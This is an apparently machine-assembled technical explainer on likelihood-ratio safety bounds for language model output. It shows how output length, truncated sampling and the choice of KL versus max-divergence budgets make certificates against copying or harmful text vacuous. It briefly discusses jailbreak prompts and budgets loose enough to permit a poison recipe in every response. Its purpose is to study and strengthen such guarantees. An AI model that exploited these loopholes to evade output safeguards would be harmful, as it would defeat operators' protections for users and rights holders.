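# How output length weakens likelihood-ratio safety bounds on generated text

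## What a likelihood-ratio safety bound promises

A likelihood-ratio safety bound is a mathematical guarantee about the text that a language model produces. It caps the factor by which any output can be more probable in the served distribution than under a reference model. The served distribution gives the probability of each output that users can receive, after any filtering, blending or selection. The reference model is one that the operator trusts to be safe, for example because its developers vetted all the training data. If the reference model would write out a certain poison recipe once in a trillion responses, and the cap is a factor of a thousand, users get the recipe at most once in a billion responses.

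Operators want such a guarantee because the models they trust are usually not the ones they want to serve. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase et al., 2026) describes this trade-off for copyright. A model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text carries less legal risk but performs worse than models trained on the open web, which sometimes recite protected books. The stronger model is the more capable and less trusted one in such a pair. A likelihood-ratio bound lets an operator use the stronger model's abilities while provably limiting how far the output distribution departs from the reference model's.

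### The probability of a text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats, until the draw is a special end marker or the text reaches a length cap. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product. For a reference model p, a prompt x and an output y of T tokens,

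p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) · p(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · p(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1}).

This is the chain rule of probability. Each factor depends on all the text before it, so the rule does not assume that the tokens are independent.

Take the three-token output "Take two tablets", with made-up probabilities:

| Token | Reference model | Served distribution | Ratio | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
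| Take | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.69 |
| two | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 1.10 |
| tablets | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Whole output | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 | 1.10 |

The last column holds the per-token log-ratio r_t, which is the natural logarithm of the served probability divided by the reference probability in the same context. It is measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.72. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the sequence log-ratio R_T is the sum of the three entries above it. A token that is less likely under the served distribution than under the reference model, like "tablets", lowers the sum.

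The surprisal S of a text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reference model assigns to it. If the model assigns "Take two tablets" a probability of 0.01, its surprisal is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6 nats.

A log-ratio describes a single output, while two standard quantities measure how far apart whole distributions are. KL divergence is the average log-ratio, weighted by each output's probability under the first distribution. Max-divergence, or Rényi divergence of order infinity, is the largest log-ratio over outputs that the first distribution can produce. In a simplified version of the example's third step, only "tablets" and "pills" can follow. The reference model gives each word probability 0.50, and the served distribution gives "tablets" 0.25 and "pills" 0.75. The log-ratios are −0.69 and 0.41, so the KL divergence is 0.25 × (−0.69) + 0.75 × 0.41, or 0.13 nats, and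 the max-divergence is 0.41 nats.

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when a harmful passage has become far more likely. Suppose the reference model gives a passage a probability of 10^−20, but users receive it once in every hundred responses, and the relative odds of all other responses are unchanged. The KL divergence is only 0.40 nats, while the max-divergence is 41 nats because the passage has become 10^18 times as likely.

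### From single outputs to events

What an operator worries about is seldom one exact string. An event is any set of outputs whose probability is of interest, such as all outputs that contain a given passage. Write q for the served distribution and K for the budget, the most divergence in nats that a method allows over the whole output. Suppose that for every output y,

q(y | x) ≤ e^K · p(y | x),

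which is the same as a max-divergence of at most K. The probability of an event E is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs in it, so adding up both sides over E gives

q(E | x) = Σ q(y | x) ≤ Σ e^K · p(y | x) = e^K · p(E | x).

This proves the bound, because if no output is more than e^K times as likely, no event is either. If S is the event's surprisal, the bound becomes q(E | x) ≤ e^(K−S). With a budget of K = 10 nats, an event with a surprisal of 30 nats has a probability of at most e^−20, about two in a billion. A proved upper bound of this kind is called a certificate. It is vacuous when K ≥ S, because the upper bound is then at least 1.

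The bound goes back to Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, who measure in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats) and so write the factor as 2^k. They also prove a version for KL divergence. A KL budget allows individual outputs to exceed the factor e^K, so the simple sum no longer works. The KL version therefore assumes that the log-ratio is rarely far from its mean, and adds a term to the bound for when it is. Published budgets differ in which divergence they use. For instance, He and colleagues state their main guarantee in KL divergence and extend it to max-divergence in an appendix.

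### Near access-freeness

The property Vyas and colleagues defined, near access-freeness, is modeled on copyright law. In the United States and many other countries, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Vyas and colleagues treat access as a counterfactual by positing, for each protected work C, a safe model trained without C. A model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, its output distribution diverges from the corresponding safe model's by at most k. The safe model could reproduce a long passage of C only by accident, with a probability that they expect to shrink exponentially with the passage's length. The event bound then limits the served model's probability of reproducing the passage to a multiple of the safe model's.

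Training a separate model for every protected work would be impractical, so the method splits the data into two halves and trains one model on each. If a work occurs in only one half, one of the two models was trained without it. The simplest algorithm takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for every possible output, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Before rescaling, they sum to the overlap of the two models, which is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no possible outputs in common. Rescaling divides each probability by the overlap, so the budget is minus the logarithm of the overlap. An overlap of one half gives a budget of 0.69 nats. If the overlap is zero, no served distribution has a finite budget against both models.

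### No list of harms, and any prompt

The proof holds for any event. This is the main attraction of the approach, because the alternatives need somebody to define harm in advance. A blocklist stops the passages on it but, as Vijayavallabh (2026) notes in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, does not protect a work that nobody listed. *C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies a bound on risk as defined by a guardrail classifier, so harm that the classifier misses does not count. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also relies on a function that labels outputs as harmful. The number of possible outputs is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length, which is too many to enumerate, so that method has to estimate bounds on the probability of harm.

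However, getting a number for a particular event still requires knowing its probability under the reference model. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted to bound the chance that a chatbot strays off its assigned topic. They found the sum over all forbidden responses intractable because the set grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe it precisely, so they certify the worst single response in a finite test set instead. This guarantee is weaker because a harmful idea with millions of paraphrases can be far more probable than any one of them.

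The bound can also hold for every prompt, including one that an attacker has tuned against the system. A jailbreak then cannot push an output's probability under the served distribution past e^K times its probability under the reference model, but it may still raise the reference model's probability. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a text to be printed and then supplies the text. A model that never trained on the text will print it too, so the bound holds without ruling out the output. They consider this the right result for copyright, since a word processor does not infringe when a user pastes a poem into it. It is less reassuring when the concern is harmful content. Emde and colleagues avoid the problem by withholding the prompt from their reference model, which scores the response alone, so an attacker's prompt cannot change the score a response receives.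 However, a sensible answer can look improbable without its question.

### What the bound takes for granted

Every certificate of this kind is relative to a reference model. If that model leaks with some probability, the bound allows the served model to leak with up to e^K times that probability. Vijayavallabh points out that drawing several answers from a web-trained model and serving the most common one satisfies a small budget against that model, yet certifies nothing about copyright. The reference model also includes its decoding settings. Temperature, for example, sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, so the same weights at two temperatures are two different reference models, and each needs its own vetting.

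The guarantee also covers only one response at a time, and log-ratios add up over successive responses as they do over tokens. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that for any k above zero, there is a model that is k-near access-free relative to pure coin flips, but from which a user can recover the entire training set word for word, with probability above 0.99, by sending enough queries. The construction is contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in many natural settings. But an operator worried about a user who sends many queries has to limit the total log-ratio over the whole conversation, or over all conversations.

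Applying a likelihood-ratio bound also requires computing the models' probabilities. He and colleagues need access to both models' logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, and their token-level method also needs the two models to share a vocabulary. To get such a pair, they trained a reference model, TinyComma 1.8B, with the Llama 3.1 tokenizer. Language models are otherwise convenient because a text has only one generation path, its own sequence of tokens, so the log-ratio of a given output is easy to compute. An image from a diffusion model can arise along many paths of gradual denoising, and its probability is a sum over all of them, which Vyas and colleagues could not readily compute. Even for text, though, a budget has to cover every possible output, and *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) describes the budget for a given prompt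 as hard to calculate or even estimate in practice.

### Zeros and truncated sampling

The last requirement is shared support. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. If the served distribution can produce an output that the reference model cannot, the ratio for that output has a zero denominator, and no finite K can bound it. He et al. assume that their two models have the same support because softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, normally gives every token a probability above zero.

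That is true of the models, but often false of the way people sample from them. Most decoding software can truncate the distribution at each step, discarding improbable tokens before sampling. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists the usual rules. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, and min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. Under each rule, the sampler gives the discarded tokens zero probability and divides the remaining probabilities by their total (Wang, Steeves and Liu, *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, 2026).

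Suppose the reference model gives four candidate tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.04. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the first three, which total 0.96, and drops the fourth. If the served distribution also gives the fourth token 0.04, the log-ratio for that token is 0 before the reference model is truncated and infinite afterward. An output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the truncated reference model also gives zero probability to every output that continues through that token.

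The zero is easy to miss. Wang and colleagues note that vLLM, a common program for running language models, returns log-probabilities from before truncation by default. An operator who computes ratios from those numbers would record 0 for the fourth token and not see the problem. *Stale but Stable* (2026) deals with the same mismatch in reinforcement learning, where the training program compares a model with a sampler that may have truncated. It describes fixing the mismatch by either applying the sampler's truncation to the other model too or turning truncation off. For a safety bound, the first means removing from the served distribution every token that the reference sampler drops, and the second means vetting the reference model without truncation, including its improbable tokens.

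Truncating only the served model loosens the bound much less. If the reference model is untruncated and the served model is the same model with top-p set to 0.95, the surviving tokens hold at least 95% of the probability, so rescaling raises each token's probability by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or 0.051 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, that can add up to 51 nats, even though the served model is no stronger than the reference.

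### Three uses and a common difficulty

Researchers have used the bound for three main purposes. The original one is copyright. Anchored decoding, a method by He and colleagues, blends a stronger model with a reference model token by token within a budget. The second is keeping a model on topic. VALID, by Emde and colleagues, rejects responses that are too improbable under a small model of the permitted subject. The third is limiting a newly optimized policy, meaning a model or agent that further training has changed in untested ways. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) caps the likelihood ratio between the new policy and an older safe one, and sets the cap using data from the older policy.

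When the output is a long text, all of these uses run into the same arithmetic. Emde and colleagues illustrate it with a stronger model that gives every token a probability of 0.1. On an on-topic response their reference model gives each token 0.05, and on an off-topic one 0.01, so the log-ratios are ln 2 and ln 10 per token. Ten off-topic tokens accumulate 23 nats. A perfectly acceptable answer of 100 tokens accumulates 69, a factor of about 10^30. For any steady log-ratio of c per token,

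R_T = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T = cT.

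## How the log-ratio grows with length

In the example from Emde and colleagues, the per-token ratio is constant, so R_T is exactly proportional to length. In real text the per-token log-ratio varies and is sometimes negative, so two outputs of the same length can have very different totals. Probability theory can still predict the average total, how much totals vary around it, a value that almost no total exceeds, and how quickly larger deviations become rare.

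In a toy example, two models share a vocabulary of two symbols, A and B, and ignore the context. The reference model p gives each symbol a probability of 0.5. The other model, q, generates the text and gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. Each A adds ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182 nats, to R_T, and each B adds ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.223 nats.

### Average growth

The average contribution of one symbol is 0.6 × 0.182 + 0.4 × (−0.223), or 0.0201 nats. This is the KL divergence of q from p for a single symbol. Averages add, so 1,000 symbols have an expected log-ratio of 20.1 nats.

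Real models look at the context, so their divergence changes from step to step. Let d_t be the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after the text so far:

d_t = Σ_v q(v | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) · ln [ q(v | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) / p(v | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) ],

where v runs over the vocabulary. With the earlier text held fixed, d_t is the average of r_t over the possible next tokens. Averaging over the earlier text as well, and adding up the steps, gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

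KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[R_T] = E_q[d_1] + E_q[d_2] + … + E_q[d_T].

He and colleagues use this rule to turn a budget for the whole output into budgets for single tokens. The rule also shows that, because KL divergence is never negative, the expected log-ratio never decreases as the output gets longer, and stays level only where the two models agree exactly.

E_q is an average over text generated by q. When the reference model generates the text instead, A and B are equally common, and the average contribution per symbol is −0.0204 nats. The log-ratio for a thousand symbols then averages −20.4 nats instead of 20.1. An operator who measures log-ratios on the reference model's outputs will therefore get the wrong sign, and one who measures them on a fixed collection of human writing will get a number that need not match the average for either model's outputs.

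### Typical spread

In the toy example the symbols are independent, so the variances of their log-ratios add. One log-ratio has a variance of 0.0395 and a standard deviation of 0.199 nats, so the sum of T of them has a standard deviation of 0.199 · √T. The mean of the sum grows in proportion to T, so it is smaller than the standard deviation for short outputs but larger for long ones.

At 100 symbols, the mean and standard deviation of the log-ratio are both 2.0 nats, and about 18% of q's outputs are more probable under the reference model. At 1,000 symbols, the mean is 20.1 nats and the standard deviation is 6.3, so about 95% of outputs fall between 8 and 32 nats. The spread is smaller relative to the mean, but the likelihood ratios of these outputs still range from about 3,000 to about 80 trillion.

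### A ceiling with a stated failure probability

A standard deviation says little about the rare outputs that matter for safety. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality bounds them using only the range L, the distance between the smallest and largest values that r_t can take. For any ε above zero,

Pr(R_T − E_q[R_T] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε² / (T·L²)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

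ε = L · √(T · ln(1/δ) / 2).

In the toy example, L is 0.182 + 0.223, or 0.405 nats. With T = 1,000 and δ = 10^−6, ε is 33.7 nats. Adding ε to the mean gives a ceiling of about 54 nats, which at most one output in a million exceeds. The worst case, an output of 1,000 As, has a log-ratio of 182 nats but a probability of about 10^−222.

| Symbols | Mean (nats) | Standard deviation | Ceiling at δ = 10^−6 | Worst case |
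|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 18.2 |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 6.3 | 53.8 | 182.3 |

At 10 symbols the ceiling is useless because it is above the worst case. An all-A output of that length has a probability of 0.6%, which is not rare. By 1,000 symbols the ceiling is less than a third of the worst case. The allowance for chance exceeds the mean until about 2,800 symbols.

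The worst-case column gives the max-divergence between the two models, which grows by 0.182 nats per symbol, nine times as fast as the KL divergence. A max-divergence budget that allowed q unchanged would have to be at least as large as the log-ratio of the all-A output, even though that output will practically never occur.

Freedman's inequality can lower the ceiling because it takes the variance into account as well as the range. Let b be the most by which r_t can exceed its expected value, and let v be the total variance of the T log-ratios. Then

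Pr(R_T − E_q[R_T] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−ε² / (2v + 2bε/3)).

In the toy example this also gives 54 nats. When two symbols are nearly equally likely, the log-ratio has almost the largest variance its range allows, so knowing the variance does not help. It does help when large log-ratios are possible but rare. Suppose r_t can vary over a range of 10 nats but has a standard deviation of only 1 nat. For 1,000 tokens and a failure probability of 10^−6, the Azuma-Hoeffding allowance is 831 nats and Freedman's is about 219.

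### Exponentially rare deviations

Both inequalities are somewhat loose. In the toy example the true probability of exceeding 53.8 nats is about two in 100 million, not one in a million. Cramér's theorem gives the exact rate at which large deviations become rare, provided that the tokens are independent and all have the same distribution. For any per-token level a above the mean,

Pr(R_T ≥ aT) ≈ e^(−I(a)·T), where I(a) = max over λ of [λa − ln E_q(e^(λr))].

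Here r is the log-ratio of a single token. Half of the theorem follows from Markov's inequality. For any positive λ, applying the inequality to e^(λR_T) shows that the probability is at most e^(−λaT) times the expected value of e^(λR_T). For independent tokens, that expected value is (E[e^(λr)])^T. Choosing the λ that minimizes the product gives the upper bound e^(−I(a)·T), which holds at every length. The other half of the theorem is that no faster exponential rate is possible.

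If a is 0.040 nats, twice the toy example's mean, then I(a) is 0.0052. The probability that an output's log-ratio grows at least twice as fast as the mean rate is at most 0.59 at 100 symbols, 0.0054 at 1,000 and 2 × 10^−23 at 10,000. An operator can therefore be very confident about the average rate over a long output, even though the total keeps growing. *On Concentration and Revisited Large Deviations Analysis of Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2011) uses exact rates of this kind to test a refined version of Azuma's inequality and finds it tighter than the original.

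### How quickly overlap vanishes

The same calculation shows how fast two models stop having outputs in common. An output counts toward the overlap with the smaller of its two probabilities. That is q's probability when R_T is at most 0 and p's probability when R_T is above 0, so

overlap = Pr_q(R_T ≤ 0) + Pr_p(R_T > 0).

Text from q drifts upward and text from p drifts downward, so both terms describe a deviation that becomes exponentially rare. The rate is the Chernoff information between the two single-token distributions:

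C = −min over λ in [0, 1] of ln Σ_v p(v)^λ · q(v)^(1−λ).

C is the value of I(a) at a = 0. The smaller of two numbers is never more than their weighted geometric mean, so the overlap over T independent tokens is at most e^(−CT). In the toy example, C is 0.0051 nats, so the bound halves every 137 symbols. The actual overlap is 0.74 at 10 symbols, 0.31 at 100 and about 0.001 at 1,000. Two models that differ by only ten percentage points on each symbol therefore overlap very little over a page of text, which matters for any method that accepts only outputs plausible under both.

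Statisticians use the log-ratio R_T to guess which of two models produced a text. When both models are equally likely, the best rule is to name q if R_T is positive, and its error probability is half the overlap. Nielsen (2011), in *Chernoff information of exponential families*, explains that Chernoff information is the best error exponent any rule can achieve. The log-ratio is the running total of evidence. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, study systems that repeatedly query language models about a question with two possible answers, and prove that pushing the error below α takes on the order of ln(1/α) nats of evidence. For an error of one in a million, that is about 14 nats, or roughly 700 symbols of text from q.

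For a real vocabulary, the overlap at a single token is easier to measure than C. *Total variation distance* is 1 minus the overlap. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) proves that C is at least −½ · ln(1 − V²) when this distance is V for one token. In the toy example, V is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.00503, slightly below the true value of 0.00508. Tokens at different positions usually have different distributions. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for this case that is accurate up to constant factors if the tokens are treated as independent.

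### When tokens depend on the context

Real tokens are not independent. The chain rule still holds, but outputs no longer have to cluster around the mean.

Suppose both models begin with a fair coin flip. After heads they agree on every later token, and after tails they differ at every token as in the toy example. Over the next 1,000 tokens the expected log-ratio is 10 nats, but half the outputs have a log-ratio of exactly 0 and the other half average 20 nats. Making the outputs longer does not bring these two averages closer. An early choice of topic, language or format can have the same effect in a real model.

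The solution is to compare R_T with the divergences that the output actually met along the way. Write

R_T = (d_1 + … + d_T) + [(r_1 − d_1) + … + (r_T − d_T)].

Given the text so far, r_t has an average of d_t, so the difference r_t − d_t has an average of zero whatever came before. A running total of such differences is a *martingale*, like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games but may choose each game after seeing the previous results. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) states the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality for martingales in general. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

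R_T ≤ d_1 + … + d_T + L · √(T · ln(1/δ) / 2).

Here L must bound the range of r_t at every step. In the coin example, the sum of the d_t is 0 after heads and 20 after tails, so the formula is right in both cases. Freedman's inequality applies in the same way, with the variance at each step computed given the text so far.

Researchers already apply this argument to language models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) applies Azuma's inequality to token log-probabilities so that individual tokens can be treated as data points even though they depend on one another. *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Online Temperature Sampling* (2026) considers text generated by one distribution and scored by another, as when a reference model scores a stronger model's output. If the scoring model's token log-probabilities all lie between −L and 0,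 then with probability at least 1 − δ, their sum over n tokens is within L · √((n/2) · ln(2/δ)) of the sum of their conditional averages.

### Equipartition, and its limits

A related result concerns the surprisal that a single model assigns to its own text. By the asymptotic equipartition property from information theory, nearly all long outputs of a well-behaved random source have a surprisal per symbol close to the source's entropy, which is the average surprisal of its own draws. The classical versions assume that the source's statistics do not change over time. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove a version for language models without that assumption. They show that as a generated text grows longer, its surprisal per token, which they call its log-perplexity, converges to the average entropy of the next-token distributions along that text.

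Their proof requires every possible token to have a probability above some floor, and they suggest 10^−10. They also use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the probability of a text's log-perplexity being more than α standard deviations from the average entropy is at most 1/α². To test the theorem, they generated long texts with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling from the 100 most probable tokens. The log-perplexity consistently stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy.

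The result covers only half of R_T, because it predicts how probable the generated text is under its own model but not under the reference model. When Mudireddy and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B score a magazine article and a text by ChatGPT, Llama's log-perplexity was several standard deviations above its average entropy. A reference model's entropy is therefore a poor predictor of the surprisal it will assign to a stronger model's text, so the operator has to run both models on the stronger model's outputs.

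Even with convergence, the log-ratio may grow unevenly. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of plausible next tokens at successive positions in text from Llama-3-70B and its instruction-tuned version. In most cases this number fell as the text went on, and it started far lower in the instruction-tuned model. Inserting unexpected text could raise it again. They measured each model separately, not a log-ratio, but their results are a reason not to extrapolate from the first 50 tokens to the next 950.

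### Heavy tails and concentrated divergence

The range L is a bigger obstacle in practice. In the toy example it is 0.405 nats, but a real vocabulary contains tokens that are plausible under one model and nearly impossible under the other. With a floor of 10^−10 on both models' probabilities, r_t can be anything from −23 to 23 nats. The Azuma-Hoeffding allowance for 200 tokens at a failure probability of 10^−6 is then about 1,700 nats.

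Because d_t is an average, a small value does not rule out such jumps. Freedman's inequality gives less weight to rare jumps, but it requires a bound on the variance in every context the output may reach. A sample of ordinary outputs can estimate this variance but cannot bound it.

Divergence can also be concentrated in a small number of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models wrote 32 solutions to each problem in a mathematics competition, and the team compared their next-token distributions with the original model's at every position. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the one trained with the more conservative SimpleRL. On average, it was highest at the start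 of a response and rose slightly again near the end.

Token identity did not determine where the models differed. The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences had low divergence. An operator therefore could not find the high-divergence positions with a list of words. These few positions also mattered a great deal, since inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the original model's text progressively recovered the gains from training.

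The team used Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that cannot exceed 0.69 nats, partly because KL divergence can be undefined after top-p truncation. Its figures therefore show where two models differ, but not how many nats R_T gains there. When divergence is this concentrated, R_T rises in steps rather than steadily, so an average rate predicts its growth over short spans badly. Training the same model to imitate example texts changed its distributions at far more positions, so sparsity is not a general property of fine-tuning.

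### Measured growth

Vijayavallabh measured the growth with TinyComma-1.8B as the reference model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the stronger model, a pair that an operator might use. The 500 ordinary prompts comprised 200 questions, 150 story premises and 150 requests for biographies. Anchored decoding generated up to 200 tokens per response at temperature 1.0, without a chat template, under budgets from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, for a total of 16,500 logged outputs. At the largest budget the limit never took effect, so users would have received the stronger model unchanged.

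There the KL divergence averaged 0.857 nats per token, 43 times the rate in the toy example. The total averaged 171.3 nats, which corresponds to a factor of about 10^74. Within an output, the accumulated divergence grew almost linearly, and position alone explained about 99% of its variation.

Vijayavallabh repeated the measurement with three other pairs:

| Reference model | Stronger model | Nats per token | Average total (nats) |
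|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma-1.8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.857 | 171.3 |
| TinyComma-1.8B | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.909 | 148.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.617 | 123.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.303 | 60.6 |

The last two reference models are not safe models and serve only for comparison. Closely related models diverge more slowly, but even between two instruction-tuned Llama models, the log-ratio reaches 60 nats in a response of at most 200 tokens. The 70B model has the highest rate but not the highest total, presumably because more of its responses ended early.

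The divergence was spread more evenly across the sequence than in the Qwen experiments. The 1% of steps with the highest divergence contributed only 5.8% of the total, and it took 64% of the sequence to account for 90%. This is probably because TinyComma and Llama were trained separately on different data, whereas each Qwen pair consisted of a model and another derived from it. For a separately trained reference model, it is therefore reasonable to assume, as a first estimate, that the average log-ratio grows at a constant rate.

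The overlap at single tokens was also low, averaging 0.60 in Vijayavallabh's later analysis of 500 outputs, where the budget was so large that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was almost always served unchanged. That is a total variation distance of 0.40. If the tokens were independent, each one would multiply the upper bound on the overlap by about √(1 − 0.40²), or 0.92, and the overlap of whole 200-token outputs would be below one in ten million.

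Individual outputs varied much more than these averages suggest. Vijayavallabh also took 1,500 outputs that the stronger model had written for the same prompts and summed the realized log-ratios r_t in each of their 226,136 windows of 50 tokens. The median was 40.3 nats, the 90th percentile 63.9, the 99th percentile 92.5 and the maximum 188.7. Summing d_t instead gave a median of 40.7, a 90th percentile of 59.6 and a 99th percentile of 85.8. If the models diverged at the same rate in every context, the sums of d_t would all be equal. Much of the variation therefore comes from differences between contexts rather than from random token sampling, and a forecast that treats tokens as independent would miss it.

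Memorized text is one such context. On 3,300 outputs for prompts taken from protected books, the average rate was 0.911 nats per token, only 6% higher than on ordinary prompts. The difference is clearer in the tail. He and colleagues paired TinyComma 1.8B with Llama 3.1 70B, which reproduces some books verbatim. They used 180 prompts from each of three sources: excerpts from copyrighted novels, requests for biographies, and story prompts posted on Reddit after Llama's training data ended. The story prompts resemble the novels in style but cannot have been memorized, so they separate the effect of memorization from that of genre. For each prompt, they sampled 50 tokens from Llama and computed the KL divergence at every step.

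The values for the novels were higher overall and had the heaviest tail, with steps at any given divergence above the 90th percentile of all the values combined being most common in continuations of the novels. This is because when the stronger model is nearly certain of the next word in a memorized passage, d_t is approximately the surprisal of that word under the reference model. In Vijayavallabh's tests, protected passages of 64 tokens had a median surprisal of 204.8 nats under TinyComma, or 3.2 nats per token. Word-for-word recitation therefore adds to R_T almost four times as fast as ordinary text does. He and colleagues also found that copying tended to begin early in the continuation, so an average over a long response can hide the burst.

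## Testing whether a bound still rules anything out

Longer outputs need larger budgets, but a harmful event does not necessarily become less likely under the reference model as outputs get longer. The event bound q(E | x) ≤ e^(K−S) rules nothing out once the budget K reaches the event's surprisal S. Cohen notes that near access-freeness prevents copying only if the safe model's probability of producing something substantially similar to the protected work is negligibly small. For the bound to rule anything out, that probability must be below e^(−K), where K is the budget for the longest output the system can produce, or for all responses to a user combined if the user can send many queries.

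This test is no stricter than it needs to be for bounds that use only the budget and the event's surprisal. Vijayavallabh proves that no Rényi divergence moves the threshold, and that no proof using only those two quantities can do better.

### The vacuity threshold

KL divergence and max-divergence are the two ends of a family. For any α above 1, the Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(q ‖ p) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ_y q(y)^α · p(y)^(1−α).

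The Rényi divergence D_α approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and the max-divergence as α grows without limit. Higher orders give more weight to outputs that q makes much more likely than p does. D_α therefore never decreases as α rises, so a budget of K nats is a stricter condition at a higher order.

Let E be an event with reference probability e^(−S). By the theorem, for every order α from 1 to infinity, a distribution q can satisfy D_α(q ‖ p) ≤ K and give E a probability of 1 if and only if K ≥ S.

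Suppose first that K ≥ S. Let q be the reference model restricted to E, which anyone could sample by drawing reference outputs until one falls in E. Each output in E is now e^S times as likely as before, and all other outputs have probability 0. Since the ratio is the same for every output that q can produce,

D_α(q ‖ p) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ_{y in E} q(y) · e^(S(α−1)) = S.

The average and largest log-ratios are also S, so this q fits the budget at every order, and it produces E every time.

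Now suppose that K < S. Sorting the outputs into two groups, E and everything else, cannot increase a Rényi divergence. This is the data-processing inequality. If a is the probability that q gives to E, the divergence between the two-group distributions is

d_α(a) = 1/(α − 1) · ln [ a^α · e^(−S(1−α)) + (1 − a)^α · (1 − e^(−S))^(1−α) ].

At a = 1 the second term vanishes and the expression equals S. It rises continuously from 0 to S as a increases from e^(−S) to 1, so a budget below S keeps a below some value smaller than 1. The same argument works for KL divergence and max-divergence, each with its own two-group formula.

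If a reference model writes a poison recipe once in a trillion responses, the recipe has a surprisal of 27.6 nats. A system with a budget of 28 nats could put the recipe in every response without exceeding its budget, whichever divergence the budget limits.

### Below the threshold

When K is smaller than S, the strength of the bound depends heavily on the choice of divergence. The max-divergence bound, e^(K−S), shrinks exponentially as S − K grows, but the best possible bound under KL divergence is only about K/S.

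The reason is that KL divergence is an average, so a system can pay for a rare recitation with many harmless responses. Suppose that it recites a protected passage with probability a and otherwise follows the reference model. The log-ratio is about S + ln a when it recites and ln(1 − a) when it does not, so the KL divergence is approximately

aS − h(a), where h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a).

The term h(a) is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A system with a = K/S therefore stays within the budget, and Vijayavallabh shows that no system within the budget can have a greater than (K + 0.69)/S. A KL budget of half the passage's surprisal allows a system to produce the passage in half of its responses.

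For an event with a surprisal of 159.8 nats, the most that each kind of budget permits is:

| Budget K (nats) | KL divergence | Rényi order 2 | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.064 | 3 × 10^−33 | 9 × 10^−66 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 1 × 10^−24 | 2 × 10^−48 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1 × 10^−13 | 1 × 10^−26 |
| 150 | 0.94 | 0.007 | 0.00006 |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To keep the probability of this event below 1%, an operator could allow 155 nats of max-divergence but only about 1.5 nats of KL divergence. The KL version of the event bound by Vyas and colleagues can be tighter, but it assumes that the log-ratio stays near its mean, which isn't true of the reciting system above. An operator who has only a KL budget and no evidence about the spread of the log-ratio should use the bound K/S.

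### Which surprisal to compare

The effect of length depends on the event. Suppose the event is a long exact text that fills the whole output of T tokens. If the budget is k nats per token and the text has a surprisal of s nats per token, the total budget is K = kT and the total surprisal is S = sT, so the certificate is vacuous at any length when k ≥ s. When k < s, a max-divergence bound tightens as the text gets longer, but a KL bound does not. With k = 1 and s = 3.2, the KL bound stays near 0.31 at any length, while the max-divergence bound is already about 10^−48 at 50 tokens. Vijayavallabh recommends that developers publish k/s instead of k, since k alone does not show whether a text has any protection.

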